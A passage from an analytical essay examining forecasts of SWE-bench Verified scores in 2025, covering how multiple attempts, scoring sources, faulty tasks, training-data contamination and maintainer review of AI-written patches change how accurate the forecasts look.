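Some doubt remains, because the system card ties this method to the Agentless scaffold and OpenAI's paper doesn't clearly state which scaffold the early o3 used. But scores for later versions of o3 also suggest that 71.7% wasn't the best of five attempts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, averages four attempts per task and reports 71% for a version of o3 without the usual refusals. A later OpenAI chart gives the ordinary o3 69.1%. If 71.7% had been a best-of-five score, the averages for the finished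 model would probably have differed from it by more.

The exclusion didn't affect the survey's final answer, since Claude Opus 4.5 later scored well above 71.7%, but it did change how the forecasts looked during the year. By AI Digest's count, the record had risen from 55% to 70% by early May, which seemed like good progress towards the median forecast of 88%, but if o3 was counted, the record had not risen since December.

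### How the rules change the result

AI Digest's rules, which Manifold reproduced for its own market, allow any scaffold and any technique for getting better answers from a model, with two main limits. A system may try a task several times but must choose its final answer without using the hidden tests, and its computing may not cost more than paying a person to do the task equally well.

Claude Sonnet 4's standard score was 72.7%, and its score with several attempts was 80.2%. The higher score meets the rule on attempts, but it is unclear whether the computing stayed within the cost limit. *AI 2027* had forecast 85% for mid-2025, 12.3 points above the standard score and 4.8 above the higher one.

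The extra attempts removed about 27% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures. If they had removed the same share of Claude Opus 4.5's failures, its score would have risen from 80.9% to about 86%. The same calculation with Brand and Denain's two scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.3% and 70.2%, gives about 85%. The table compares the forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual standard score and the hypothetical 86%.

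| Forecast | Median | Against the standard 80.9% | Against a hypothetical 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, five forecasters | 79.8% | 1.1 points too low | about 6 points too low |
| Manifold, February 2025 | about 86% | about 5 points too high | about right |
| AI Digest survey | 88% | 7.1 points too high | about 2 points too high |
| Harvard group on Metaculus | 94.2% | 13.3 points too high | about 8 points too high |

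With the higher score, the survey and the Manifold traders would look accurate, and the best forecast in the table would become a clear underestimate. Only the Harvard group's forecast would be far too high with either score.

The source of a score can matter as much as the number of attempts. *AI in 2025*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 74%, almost seven points below Anthropic's figure. The lower number probably comes from the SWE-bench team's own tests of models in mini-SWE-agent. The team's main leaderboard also accepts more elaborate systems. If 74% had been the official result, all four medians in the table would have been 6 to 20 points too high.

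Leaving out some of the 500 tasks usually matters less. GPT-5's 74.9% means it solved about 357 of the 477 tasks OpenAI used. On the full set, it would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76.1% if it had solved them all. The actual difference is probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because their tests need internet access. It calculated that removing them would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Even so, including the missing tasks could have raised GPT-5's score to 75%.

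### Did faulty tasks hold scores near 80%?

Some forecasters had considered the benchmark's flaws. One Manifold trader thought the result would depend mainly on how many tasks were faulty, and expected a score above 90% if 3% were faulty and below 90% if 7% were. Neither error rate would explain why the record stopped at 80.9% in 2025.

Epoch AI's estimated error rate of 5 to 10% wouldn't explain it either. To make that estimate, Brand and Denain took the five best systems on the official leaderboard in mid-2025 and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They inspected 40 and judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, or 10% if they also applied it to tasks that only one or two systems had solved. They judged the tasks strictly because they wanted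 an upper limit.

Epoch AI also found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model in Epoch's own tests. No single model had solved that many, but those tasks were all solvable, so a score near 80% still left room for improvement.

OpenAI found many more faults when it examined the benchmark again in February 2026. It selected 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the description, so a correct fix fails if it uses another name. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

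Claude Opus 5 later solved at least 67 of those 82 tasks, since it failed only 15 in the whole benchmark. If all 82, about 16% of the benchmark, had been impossible, no system could have scored above about 84%, which would have explained much of the slowdown near 80%.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that memory helps with such tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework involved, had added this setting in about version 4.1.

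OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out anything they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did this for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them.

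This doesn't show how many points memorised answers add. A model can be capable of working out a fix even if it has memorised it, and a stronger model may be better at guessing what a project's developers would have done. OpenAI's reviewers may also have called some merely difficult tasks impossible. Still, a system can pass a test with unstated requirements only by guessing them or having memorised them, so the scores above 90% probably overstate how well models fix unfamiliar bugs.

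Contamination could also change the survey's result. AI Digest's rules let it lower or reject a score that contamination has raised substantially. Claude Opus 4.5, whose score settled the question, was one of the three models that had memorized answers. If the result were lowered, the high forecasts would be further off, and so would those of the five Metaculus forecasters if the adjustment was more than a couple of points.

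### Would project maintainers accept the patches?

Even someone who forecast the score perfectly wouldn't have known how many of the patches were good enough to use. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study of this question in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

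The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had already accepted them all. METR used this rate as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the hidden tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points lower than their benchmark scores.

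The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported bug, even though they passed the tests. METR also found weak evidence that the share of acceptable patches was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error.

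METR doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each model had one chance to submit, whereas a human programmer usually revises after getting the maintainers' comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems.
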